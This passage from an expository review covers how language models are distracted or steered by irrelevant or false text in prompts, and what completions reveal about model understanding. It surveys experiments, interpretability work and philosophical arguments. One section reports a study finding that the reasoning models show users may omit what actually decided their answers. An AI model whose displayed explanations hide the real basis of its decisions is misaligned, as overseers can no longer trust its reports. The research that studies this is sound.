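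| Its number is similar in size to the problem's numbers | 70.2% | 74.6% |

A common error was to use the irrelevant number in the calculation, but there were others. In another problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months. After a sentence about her neighbour buying shampoo every ten months, the model calculated Maria's yearly spending by multiplying 8 by 12 instead of 6. The added sentence caused this error even though the model didn't use the number ten.

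The model solved every version of only 6% of the problems. This figure depends on the number of versions, which averaged 40 per problem. A model that solved each version 98% of the time, with independent errors, would solve all 40 only 45% of the time. Even so, the 72.4% figure alone does not show how few problems the model solved reliably.

Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy to 77.8% and the share of problems it solved in every version to 15%. Taking the majority answer from 20 samples raised these figures to 88.1% and 30%. At least one of the 20 answers was right for 99.7% of problems, so the irrelevant sentence often made a wrong answer more common without eliminating the right one.

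Newer models still have this weakness. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that irrelevant material affected both the steps models chose and their arithmetic. *BanglaMATH* (2025) reports that two irrelevant details lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20%. Those problems were in Bangla, so the drop may be smaller in English.

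### An instruction to follow or ignore the text

An instruction can change the answer while leaving the repetition in the prompt almost unchanged. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave models the statement "The capital of France is London" and asked for the capital. One version of the prompt told the model to ignore the context, and the other to listen only to it. A model passed only if it answered "Paris" in the first case and "London" in the second. Because "London" appears once in each prompt, repetition can't explain a change in the answer.

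The researchers trained the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B on this task and found that a single direction in the residual stream after layer 16 represents the choice. When they removed the written instruction and set the model's position along this direction instead, the model passed 83% of the pairs, compared with 95% with the instruction. Using the same direction in the instruction-tuned model without the extra training gave a pass rate of 73%. In the base model, this failed completely unless the prompt also contained examples.

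The models followed the text better when it stated the answer outright than when they had to calculate with a false statement, such as using "5+1=8" to work out (5+1)/2. A high score on questions about capitals may therefore show that an instruction can turn copying on and off, rather than that the model can reason from whatever the text states.

Current commercial models almost always follow a false statement in the prompt unless the prompt discourages it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film. When a false statement came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 gave it 98.4%. When told to use their own knowledge, the five models followed the statement between 6% and 71% of the time.

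In another condition, the prompt showed the model's own earlier answer before it introduced a source that contradicted it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then followed the source 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. Jeripity Venkata attributes the fall to competition between the source and the model's knowledge. But because the earlier answer was in the prompt, surface repetition also favoured that answer. The prompt also stated that the source disagreed, which might make a model more cautious.

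The models followed the source less often when the fact was well known. Llama 4 Maverick followed it on 84.6% of the most obscure facts and 53.8% of the most famous. The exact percentages are uncertain because the scoring searched replies for names and may have counted some that mentioned the false answer only to reject it.

According to *Task Matters* (2025), models relied more on their own knowledge when a passage was less plausible. This helped on tasks that called for that knowledge. Conflicts between the passage and the models' knowledge had little effect on tasks that required almost no knowledge.

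### A question in place of an unfinished sentence

A question can remove the match that sequence copying depends on, but it can also add repetition. If the question lists labelled answers, every candidate already appears in the prompt, and the model has to choose a letter. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) compares this format with one that scores each answer as a continuation, where the answer's length and how common its words are can also affect the score.

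The same repetition can have opposite effects in the two formats. *Automatic or Controlled?* (Ren and Wang, 2026) tested 15 base and instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the models classified words as living or nonliving, and each word appeared four times with other words in between. In the other, they completed sentences. One sentence was about why James had to see his doctor, and "rash", which had already completed other sentences, was a possible but unlikely ending.

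| Measure | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Classification: change in the right label's lead, in log-probability | +5.04 to +6.89 | Smaller, and negative in two models |
| Completion: change in the repeated word's log-probability | +2.11 to +4.12 | +0.61 to +1.85 |

If the logarithms are natural, the repeated ending became 8 to 62 times as probable in the base models and about 2 to 6 times as probable in the tuned ones. In the tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, repetition made classification worse but still made the repeated word more likely in the sentences.

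Most of the gain in classification seems to come from the model's earlier answers. When Ren and Wang replaced those answers with dots, the base models' average gain fell to 0.70, about 15% of its original size. A model that has already seen "horse" followed by "living" can copy the label. In the completion task, the preceding sentence changes each time, which makes it a better measure of contextual entrainment.

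The smaller effect in tuned models seems to conflict with earlier experiments by Niu and colleagues, in which random words gained about as much in tuned Llama-3.1-8B as in the base version. Those experiments measured the logits of words that didn't fit, soon after a single mention. Ren and Wang measured the log-probabilities of words that did fit, after several mentions with other material in between. The effect of instruction tuning on entrainment may depend on these conditions.

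### A fictional or quoted frame

The framing of a prompt changes what kind of text the model is continuing. If the prompt comes from a novel in which London is the capital of Poland, a model can answer "London" and still have stored the fact that the real capital is Warsaw.

Models can also say in their replies that a claim comes from the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false statements in a marked block of facts in the system prompt, then checked whether Qwen3-8B acted on them and whether it named the prompt as their source. Before any extra training, the model sometimes went along with the false facts but almost always named the source. On simple questions, it used a false fact without naming the source in only 9% of replies. A test that recorded only the final answer would count "London" and "according to the facts provided,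 London" as the same result.

In fiction, a prompt may contain information that a character shouldn't know. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) reports that most models could correctly identify information a character had no access to, but still used it when writing the character's lines. This may be because stories often include information that the characters lack, so a model learns to continue a scene using everything in the text.

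Leaving the information out of the prompt was the most reliable solution the researchers tested. Doing so would also remove any effect of contextual entrainment, so we can't tell from this result which explanation is right. Results also depended heavily on format. Changing only the layout of the scene information moved Gemma-4-31B's result from 0 to 62 percentage points.

### Reasoning written out before the answer

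When a model writes out its reasoning, it can copy the answer from that text, just as it can from a written list of what each box contains. The reasoning can also repeat a distractor, which makes the wrong answer easier to copy.

Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, resist irrelevant details better than other models but still make errors. *DAGGER* (2026) tests this on maths problems in Bangla. When the researchers added irrelevant details to one set of problems, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 53.7% to 13.0%, even with five worked examples in the prompt. The reasoning models lost 14.2 to 19.9 points and used about five times as many tokens as standard models. The best model tested had only 8 billion parameters, so the largest reasoning models of 2026 may lose much less.

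More reasoning doesn't necessarily help a model ignore distractors. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) finds that as distractors become more similar to the question, reasoning models write more and answer less accurately. Longer distractors didn't lead to longer outputs, so the extra reasoning wasn't just a response to longer prompts. The researchers think the models treat similar distractors as useful information and work through them.

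Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal which influence determined its answer. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, asked eight models 200 questions with false statements in the prompt. In 71 cases, a model followed the statement in one condition and rejected it in another. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases that named the source of the information, then used software to compare the reasoning from the two conditions for similarity in meaning.

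| Pieces of reasoning | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same question, same answer | 0.817 |
| Same question, opposite answers | 0.784 |
| Different questions | 0.140 |

In both replies of one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that Tsutomu Seki was an astronomer who had discovered a comet and taught guitar. In one reply it then partly accepted the false claim that he was a politician, while in the other it rejected the claim.

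Reasoning can affect the answer even when similarity is high, because one sentence about whether to trust the source can decide the answer while barely changing the similarity score. In three models, the internal reasoning behind opposite answers differed more than the explanations shown to users did, with similarities of 0.709 and 0.787 respectively, although most of this gap came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The explanations users see may therefore leave out some of what distinguished the two decisions.

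### Five versions of the glass text

An experimenter can combine several of these changes to estimate the influences on a single completion. The logits in this table are invented, and in each case the model continues "The glass was".

| Version | Text before "The glass was" | "dropped" | "broken" | "full" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Tom dropped the glass on the stone floor. | 4 | 5 | 3 |
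| No context | None | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Event cancelled | Tom caught the glass before it hit the stone floor. | 1.8 | 3.2 | 3 |
| Paraphrase | Tom let the glass fall on the stone floor. | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Unrelated | Prices dropped in March. | 3.5 | 2.1 | 3 |

For simplicity, "full" always scores 3, so we can compare the other scores directly. With real data, the experimenter would first subtract the score for "full" from the other two in each row.

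The version with no context gives the world-knowledge prior, in which "full" leads "broken" by 1 and "dropped" by 2. Differences between the versions estimate the other influences:

| Influence | Comparison | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition of "dropped" in the story | Original minus paraphrase | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Repetition of "dropped" in an unrelated sentence | Unrelated minus no context | 3.5 − 1 = 2.5 |
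| Association with "broken" | Event cancelled minus no context | 3.2 − 2 = 1.2 |
| Event inference for "broken" | Paraphrase minus event cancelled | 5 − 3.2 = 1.8 |

The estimate of event inference uses the paraphrase instead of the original because neither the paraphrase nor the cancelled version contains "dropped". The two versions still differ in a few other words, so some of the 1.8 could come from association with "fall" or "caught".

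Greedy decoding would still produce "broken" after the cancelled version, so the output alone would hide this difference of 1.8.

For "broken", the prior of 2, the association of 1.2 and the event inference of 1.8 add up to the original score of 5. Each comparison starts from the score where the previous one ended, so the total would be 5 whatever the score in the cancelled version was, and the match isn't evidence that the estimates are right.

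The cancelled version has a more serious problem, because catching the glass suggests it is intact. Suppose association raises "broken" by 1.7 and the catch lowers it by 0.5. The score would still be 3.2, but the event inference in the original would be 1.3 instead of 1.8. The comparison is between a story in which the glass probably breaks and one in which it probably doesn't, rather than between an event and no event.

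The two estimates of repetition have problems too. "Fall" is related to "dropped", so the paraphrase may have raised the score for "dropped" by association, which would make the estimate of 2 too low. The unrelated sentence adds a remark about prices as well as the repeated word. Comparing it with "Prices fell in March" would control for most of that, although "fell" is also related to "dropped".

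Even perfect controls might give two different figures because the influences interact. For example, copy suppression could be stronger after the story, where "dropped" is already more likely than after a sentence about prices. Repeating the word would then have less effect after the story.

A sixth version can test for an interaction: "Tom dropped the glass but caught it before it hit the stone floor." It contains "dropped" but cancels the impact. If repetition always added 2, "dropped" would score 3.8 here, which is 2 more than in the other cancelled version. If it scores 4.6 instead, repetition adds 2.8 when Tom catches the glass and 2 when he doesn't, and the experimenter should report both figures instead of averaging them.

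### One wording and many

All six versions are about one glass, so the results could depend on that story. A better test would use perhaps 30 stories with different people, objects and events, each written in all six versions. Suppose the estimate of event inference averages 1.8 across the stories. If nearly all of them give values between 1 and 2.5, the model generally takes account of what happened. If half give 3.6 and half give 0, the average is the same, but the model responds to some events and not to others.

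To learn what a model tends to do with a kind of text, the experimenter should test several wordings, chosen before seeing any results, since it is easy to find one that produces the expected answer. The set should also include different formats. Ren and Wang repeated their classification test with three versions of the instructions and found the same difference between the base and tuned Llama 3 models each time. But the role-playing result for Gemma-4-31B changed completely with the layout, which a test with only one layout would not have shown.

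## What completions can show about understanding

An experimenter can estimate how much repetition, association and the described event each contributed to a completion by comparing several versions of the text. People often conclude from such results that a model does or doesn't understand what it reads. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on what they mean by understanding and on what else could have produced the same words.

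### What "understanding" can mean

Many philosophers hold that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from this view and distinguish three kinds of understanding that a language model might have. The last column of this table applies them to Tom's glass.

| Kind | What the model needs | Example |
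|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | One internal representation of a thing, however the text describes it | "The glass", "the tumbler" and "it" all activate the same representation |
| State-of-the-world | Facts about things, including facts that change | The glass was whole and is now broken |
| Principled | A general rule that covers many facts | Brittle things tend to break when they hit something hard |

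Researchers set different standards for understanding. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, 2020) that comprehension means interpreting a text, which includes tracking objects and events over time. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller require a link between words and something outside language. A more lenient standard is "abstract understanding", the kind people have of a war they have only read about. It requires neither senses nor conscious experience. People show abstract understanding of a subject by defining its terms, using them correctly, summarising the subject and answering questions about it in their own words.

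A model could meet one of these standards and fail another, so two people who agree about every completion can still disagree about whether the model understands.

### The argument from failure

Marcus gave GPT-2 the beginnings of short texts about simple events. When the narrator put two trophies on a table and then added another, the model gave the total as five. When the narrator put one cookie on each of four plates, it gave 24 cookies. Marcus concluded that the system had no idea what it was talking about, although it wrote fluently and usually stayed on topic. This table lists the premises of his argument and an objection to each.

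| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 got simple events wrong. | An answer drawn at random doesn't show which answer the model scored highest. |
| A system that followed the events would have got them right. | The same system may succeed with other wording or another kind of test. |
| Predicting the next word is different from interpreting the text. | A network may learn to interpret text because that helps it predict. |

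One of Marcus's examples shows the randomness in GPT-2's output. GPT-2 continued the same text about a man from Delphi, in Greece, three times, and gave his most likely language as Greek, then Latin, then "Coptic Arabic". Sampling could produce these three answers even if "Greek" had the highest score every time. The variation is still a good reason not to rely on GPT-2's output, which was part of Marcus's point.

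The objection about wording has more evidence. Later in 2020, users tried similar prompts on GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2. One user presented the questions as a conversation with the physicist Stephen Hawking. For two plates with one cookie on each, GPT-3 answered two. For three plates it answered eight, but it then wrote the questioner's next line, which corrected the total to three. A test that stopped after GPT-3 answered eight would have recorded only the error.

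A correct answer is weaker evidence of understanding if it took many attempts to get. Another user asked about four plates with two cookies on each and needed about 20 attempts to get the answer eight. A program that picked a whole number from one to ten at random would have an 88% chance of being right at least once in 20 attempts. Even the successful reply included the claim that there were four cookies before it gave the answer as eight. When somebody else wrote the same problem as a textbook exercise, GPT-3 gave the right total.

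In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis list the results of 157 tests that Douglas Summers-Stay ran for them in August 2020. They concluded in MIT Technology Review (Marcus and Davis, 2020) that GPT-3 was still unreliable and its causal understanding shaky. The tests show that GPT-3 sometimes failed at commonsense reasoning, but they can't show how often, because the selection was biased. Marcus and Davis made the tests difficult on purpose, tried them first on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and left out those the game answered sensibly.

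Later models did better on tasks of this kind. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 could keep track of changing situations, especially when they wrote out their steps. Models from the previous generation often solved the early steps but failed on later ones, which suggests they had some ability to track changes, but a limited one.

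The kind of test matters as much as the wording. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) reports two tests based on short stories in which somebody tidies a room and moves objects from place to place. In one test, the model had to write where an object ended up. In the other, the researchers compared the model's scores for two continuations, only one of which took the object from the right place. Pythia models, which have had no instruction tuning, did no better than chance at writing the answer, but the one with 410 million parameters was about as accurate as people when the researchers compared scores.

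### Whether people would pass the same standard

Drożdż and Heilbron gave the same stories to 48 people, who had 40 seconds to read each one and 15 seconds to respond. Participants who scored at least 50% on a test were right 75.3% of the time when they wrote the answer and 79.3% when they chose between two. Written answers were correct 87.2% of the time for the simplest stories and 65.0% for stories with three objects. Two models with about 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, were almost always right at every level.

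Many of these people also gave wrong answers, and we usually put such errors down to limited attention or memory rather than a complete failure to follow events. It is fair to consider similar explanations for a model's errors. But they don't account well for GPT-2's error with the trophies, because adding one to two takes hardly any memory. Drożdż and Heilbron compared how often people and models made errors, and they note that the kinds of error may differ.

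Readers' brain responses to the museum story showed that association affects people too, so a model's sensitivity to related words doesn't set it apart from them. According to Beckmann and Queloz, people differ from models in being able to notice a misleading shortcut and override it.

### Prediction and interpretation

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told The New Yorker that predicting the next word perfectly would be equivalent to understanding. Marcus replied that people constantly understand sentences they didn't predict. Shakespeare's audience may not have expected him to compare somebody to a summer's day, but they could still work out what he meant.

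This is a good objection to equating prediction with understanding, but it doesn't show that a system trained to predict can't interpret. As Beckmann and Queloz argue, we can infer little from the training task about how the trained network performs it. A network that counted the trophies would predict the next word better than one that had learned only that a number should come next, so training could favor counting.

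Defenders of GPT-2 also pointed to its handling of single concepts. Given a sentence about Indiana Jones ducking to avoid being "decapitated", it produced eleven definitions of the word. Nearly all involved cutting or killing, so the concept seemed mostly right, though only one definition mentioned a head. Critics answered with a sentence in which GPT-2 gave the same reason, that recycling doesn't help the environment, for both supporting and opposing recycling. The model had connected recycling with the environment but had not kept track of whether the effect was good or bad.

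People who can define a word can usually reason with it, so a vocabulary test gives some evidence of both abilities. GPT-2's sentence about recycling suggests that a model can define a word without being able to reason with it. Some critics concluded that "understand" should apply only to systems that can reason with their concepts. Much of this disagreement was about how to use the word, since both sides accepted that GPT-2 could often define a term and often failed to reason with it.

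### The argument from success

Suppose a model scores "broken" above both "dropped" and "full" in the glass text. Repetition favours "dropped" and the world-knowledge prior favours "full", so it is tempting to conclude that the model must have represented what happened to the glass. The argument has these premises:

1. The model chose the consequence of the event.
2. Neither repetition nor the prior can explain that choice.
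3. Only a representation of the situation could explain it instead.

An experimenter can check the first two claims by reading the scores and changing the text. The third claim is false as stated, because association could also favour "broken", as it favoured "in love" in the word vectors Michaelov and colleagues tested.

The same objection applies to evidence from people. If word associations are enough to produce the peanut effect in a program, the effect in a listener's brain doesn't show that the listener built a situation model. Michaelov and colleagues draw this conclusion, though they accept that people may well use situation models.

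We have reasons besides completions to think that people represent situations. A person who has heard a story can usually retell it in new words, answer unexpected questions about it or draw the scene. Anyone who treats the same completion as evidence of understanding in a person but not in a model has to rely on evidence of this sort, because the completion is identical in both cases.

The objection also becomes harder to sustain as the supposed associations become more complex. A link between "glass" and "broken" is simpler than a representation of Tom's kitchen. But if the model's preference also changed correctly when Tom caught the glass, when the glass fell on a pillow and when he dropped a spoon instead, the learned links that handled all these cases would serve the same function as a situation model. The remaining disagreement would be about how the network stores the information,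 which completions alone can't settle.

### Successful predictions with and without a record

A system can make good predictions even if it represents its world poorly. Drożdż and Heilbron cite work on transformers that were trained on routes through a city and predicted almost perfectly, although their internal maps were incoherent. They also cite a model that was trained on planetary orbits but failed to recover Newton's laws.

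One model trained on the board game Othello keeps a record of the board. A single move can flip many discs, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show where the pieces stand. Researchers trained a version of GPT-2 on such lists without giving it the board or the rules. They also left out all games with one particular opening, about a quarter of the possibilities. According to Beckmann and Queloz, the model almost always chose legal moves, even in games with that opening.

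Probes could read the contents of all 64 squares from the model's internal numbers. The researchers then changed those numbers to represent a disc of the other colour, and the model made moves that were legal on the altered board but illegal on the real one. This is much stronger evidence than the legal moves alone, because it shows that the model's choices depended on its internal record of the board.

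Even this model seemed to rely less on its record towards the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules were enough by then. Othello is also a closed world with three possible states for each square. Tang and colleagues found that ordinary language models given the text about boxes retrieved information when it was needed instead of keeping a running record.

The stories about tidying a room fall between these cases, because they are close to ordinary prose but provide only outputs. Drożdż and Heilbron controlled for one kind of association by replacing objects such as keys with invented words or absurd items such as a volcano or silence. Accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the original, so the models weren't simply relying on the fact that people often keep keys in drawers.

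Repetition is harder to rule out as an explanation for right answers on the simplest stories. In one, somebody puts a photo into a bag. In the right continuation, the person takes the photo from the bag and puts it in a drawer, while in the wrong one, the person takes it from the drawer and puts it in a box. Only the right continuation repeats a place from the story, so contextual entrainment would favour it. In the published examples with several objects, both continuations repeat the same number of places. The smallest model scored 53.5% overall, barely above chance, so repetition probably gave little help in the test as a whole.

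### The argument from mechanism

Ablating some heads can remove most of a distractor's gain while leaving the right answer ranked first. Other experiments separate literal copying from translation, or stated answers from remembered ones. These results support the view that a completion can come from several processes at once, if different components supply copied words and remembered facts and the network combines them. A single answer to "does it understand?" would therefore leave out most of what we want to know.

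Beckmann and Queloz call this combination a "motley mix" of mechanisms. To add 36 and 59, for example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 runs several calculations in parallel. One estimates the total at about 92, others determine that it ends in 95 and that its last digit is 5, and together they give 95. When the model completes a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays, words such as "plays" raise the scores of sports in general, while his name raises the score of "basketball" and lowers those of the alternatives.

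Beckmann and Queloz also describe work by Merullo and colleagues (2025), who separated the weights that matter for many inputs from those that matter for only a few. Removing the second group suppressed word-for-word recitation and answers from memory, but left logical reasoning and answers based on a supplied text largely intact.

The same head can favour the stated answer for places and the remembered answer for languages, so one objection is that the components aren't cleanly separable. The argument can still hold, because it requires the processes to make different contributions but doesn't require each to have its own heads.

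Another objection is that people also mix careful reasoning with shortcuts, and we don't usually conclude that they lack understanding. Beckmann and Queloz partly accept the comparison. But they argue that people look for simple explanations that cover many cases and can use them to override a shortcut, while a language model seems to have no central control of this kind.

One example is a logical argument that begins "All apples are vegetations" and "All vegetations are institutions". If there are any apples, it follows that some apples are institutions, but models accept this less readily than a similar argument with sensible content. Researchers found a circuit that processed the logic correctly, but other mechanisms that responded to the content outweighed it. A model can therefore answer wrongly even when it contains the right procedure, and it can also reach the right answer through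 shortcuts that happen to agree with the logic.

### When structure counts as understanding

Finding information inside a network doesn't prove that the network understands it. An expert can find jet streams in the output of a climate model, but nobody would conclude that the model understands them. Beckmann and Queloz reply to this objection by arguing that the structures inside language models can do more than correlate with something in the world. For example, the Othello record has a simple format, resembles the layout of the board and affects the model's choices.

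One proposed example of conceptual understanding is a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that represents the Golden Gate Bridge. It responds to pictures of the bridge and descriptions of it in many languages, and reaches its highest levels only when the bridge is present. The pattern also affects what the model writes. When Anthropic's researchers fixed this activity at ten times its normal maximum, Claude answered a question about its own physical form by claiming to be the bridge.

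For principled understanding, they use a one-layer transformer that learned to add numbers on a loop of 113, where 55 + 71 gives 13 because 126 is 13 more than 113. At first it memorised the examples and failed on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. The researchers who examined the network found that it treats each number as an angle and combines them with formulas such as this one:

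cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

Here A and B are the angles for the two numbers. An angle of more than a full turn ends at the same point as the angle left over after the full turn, so 126 steps round the loop end at 13 without a separate subtraction. The network had learned a procedure that also worked for sums that were not in its training data.

Whether this amounts to understanding depends on the definition. If understanding means grasping connections between facts, the addition circuit has a good claim to it within its narrow subject. If it requires conscious experience or contact with the world, the circuit is irrelevant. Studies of mechanisms can therefore answer narrower questions more easily than the general one:

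| Question | Useful test |
|---|---|
| Does the model respond to who did what? | Swap the participants and keep the words |
| Does it keep a record of the situation? | Find the record with probes, then alter it and see whether the output changes |
| Has it learned a general rule? | Give it cases that can't have appeared in training |
| Does it use the rule reliably? | Vary the wording and include cases where a shortcut gives a different answer |
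| Do its words refer to things in the world? | Possibly no test that uses only text |

### What small models can show about large ones

Most measurements of copying come from open-weight models that are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. The detailed studies of attention heads often used GPT-2 or Pythia, and even the larger models in these experiments rarely had more than about 70 billion parameters. The effects may not be the same size in the leading systems, since some kinds of contextual entrainment grew with model size while others shrank, and the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B were less specialised than those of older models.

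A copying error in a small model is weak evidence that a leading system would make the same error. Copying may still influence a leading system even when it answers correctly, but outsiders often can't check because they can't see enough of the scores it gives to possible next words.

Some evidence about larger closed models comes from the companies that make them. Anthropic's researchers traced how their own models add 36 and 59 and identify Michael Jordan's sport. These traces show that the processes occur in a large commercial model, but a trace of one prompt doesn't show how common they are. Experiments on small models can show that an explanation of a completion is possible, but measuring its importance in a leading model requires experiments on that model.

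### Whether meaning can come from text alone

Some critics would reject all of this evidence because they believe that no text from a model trained only on text could show that the model understands. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces their argument to the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a person answering questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding any Chinese. Stevan Harnad (1990) compared a system whose symbols are defined only by other symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese.

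Bender and Koller (2020) adapted the argument to language models. In their thought experiment, a highly intelligent octopus taps a cable that carries messages between two people. It learns the patterns in the messages and eventually impersonates one of the people, but it has never encountered the things they write about. Bender and Koller argue that meaning connects language to something outside it, so a model trained only on text can't learn meaning, however large it becomes. On this view, a more convincing completion shows only that the model has become better at imitating people's writing.

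Several replies question whether text leaves out the connection between words and what they refer to. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), Anders Søgaard argues that a system can probably learn from text what words refer to, because the patterns in how words occur together are similar across languages and resemble patterns in other kinds of data, such as images. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) supports this with evidence that researchers can map word vectors onto vectors from image models, and then use a word to find the matching visual concept.

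This is good evidence that text preserves much of the structure of the visible world. It is less clear that a text-only model has the connection that Bender and Koller require, since researchers need access to an image model to make the mapping. The octopus could have an accurate map of how coconuts, palms and beaches are related and still not know which objects on the island the map describes.

A formal result also limits what a model can learn from text. Merrill and colleagues (2021) showed that a learner can reproduce the meanings of a language from assertions alone if each expression keeps the same value in every context. But in English, expressions such as "it" and "the glass" refer to different things in different texts, so the result doesn't guarantee that a model could learn English meanings this way.

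In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill instead challenge the requirement for a connection to the world outside the text. They argue that important parts of meaning lie in the relations among concepts. Understanding "bachelor", for example, requires connecting it with "man" and "unmarried", but not having met any particular bachelor. Beckmann and Queloz place this idea in a long philosophical tradition and use it to support their account of conceptual understanding.

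The relational view, which holds that meaning depends on how a model's internal states are related, works better for "bachelor" than for "red" or "loud", where experience seems to add something that relations leave out. On this view, completions are only indirect evidence of understanding, because a correct sentence is evidence of the right relations only when simpler causes can't explain it. Ellie Pavlick argues that objections based on missing grounding are premature until researchers have described a model's internal states, a position that *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* also summarises.

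*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, 2026) argues that a language model can meet the conditions for reference without a body. As Beckmann and Queloz explain the argument, training keeps the internal states that help a model perform its task, and this history can give a state the function of representing a particular thing. The model then makes an error if the state becomes active for something else. Critics can still ask whether the state's function is to represent the thing itself or only to predict words about it, because training on text rewards the prediction.

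Marcus also doubted that GPT-2 understood text, but he disagrees with Bender and Koller that learning only from text was the obstacle. He considers it absurd to excuse GPT-2 because it had no images, since people can understand a six-word story about unworn baby shoes without a picture. Bender and Koller could reply that readers, unlike the octopus in their thought experiment, already know about shoes and babies from experience. A person's success with the story therefore wouldn't show that a system could learn to understand from text alone.

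The thought experiment also fits some current systems less well than it fitted the models of 2020, because they are trained on pictures as well as text. The response to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge illustrates this difference. People who think understanding requires bodily experience may find pictures insufficient, but they can no longer assume that the model has received only words.

A controlled comparison measures the same thing whichever of these positions is right. Bender and Koller could accept that a model responds to what Tom did and still deny that "glass" means anything to it.
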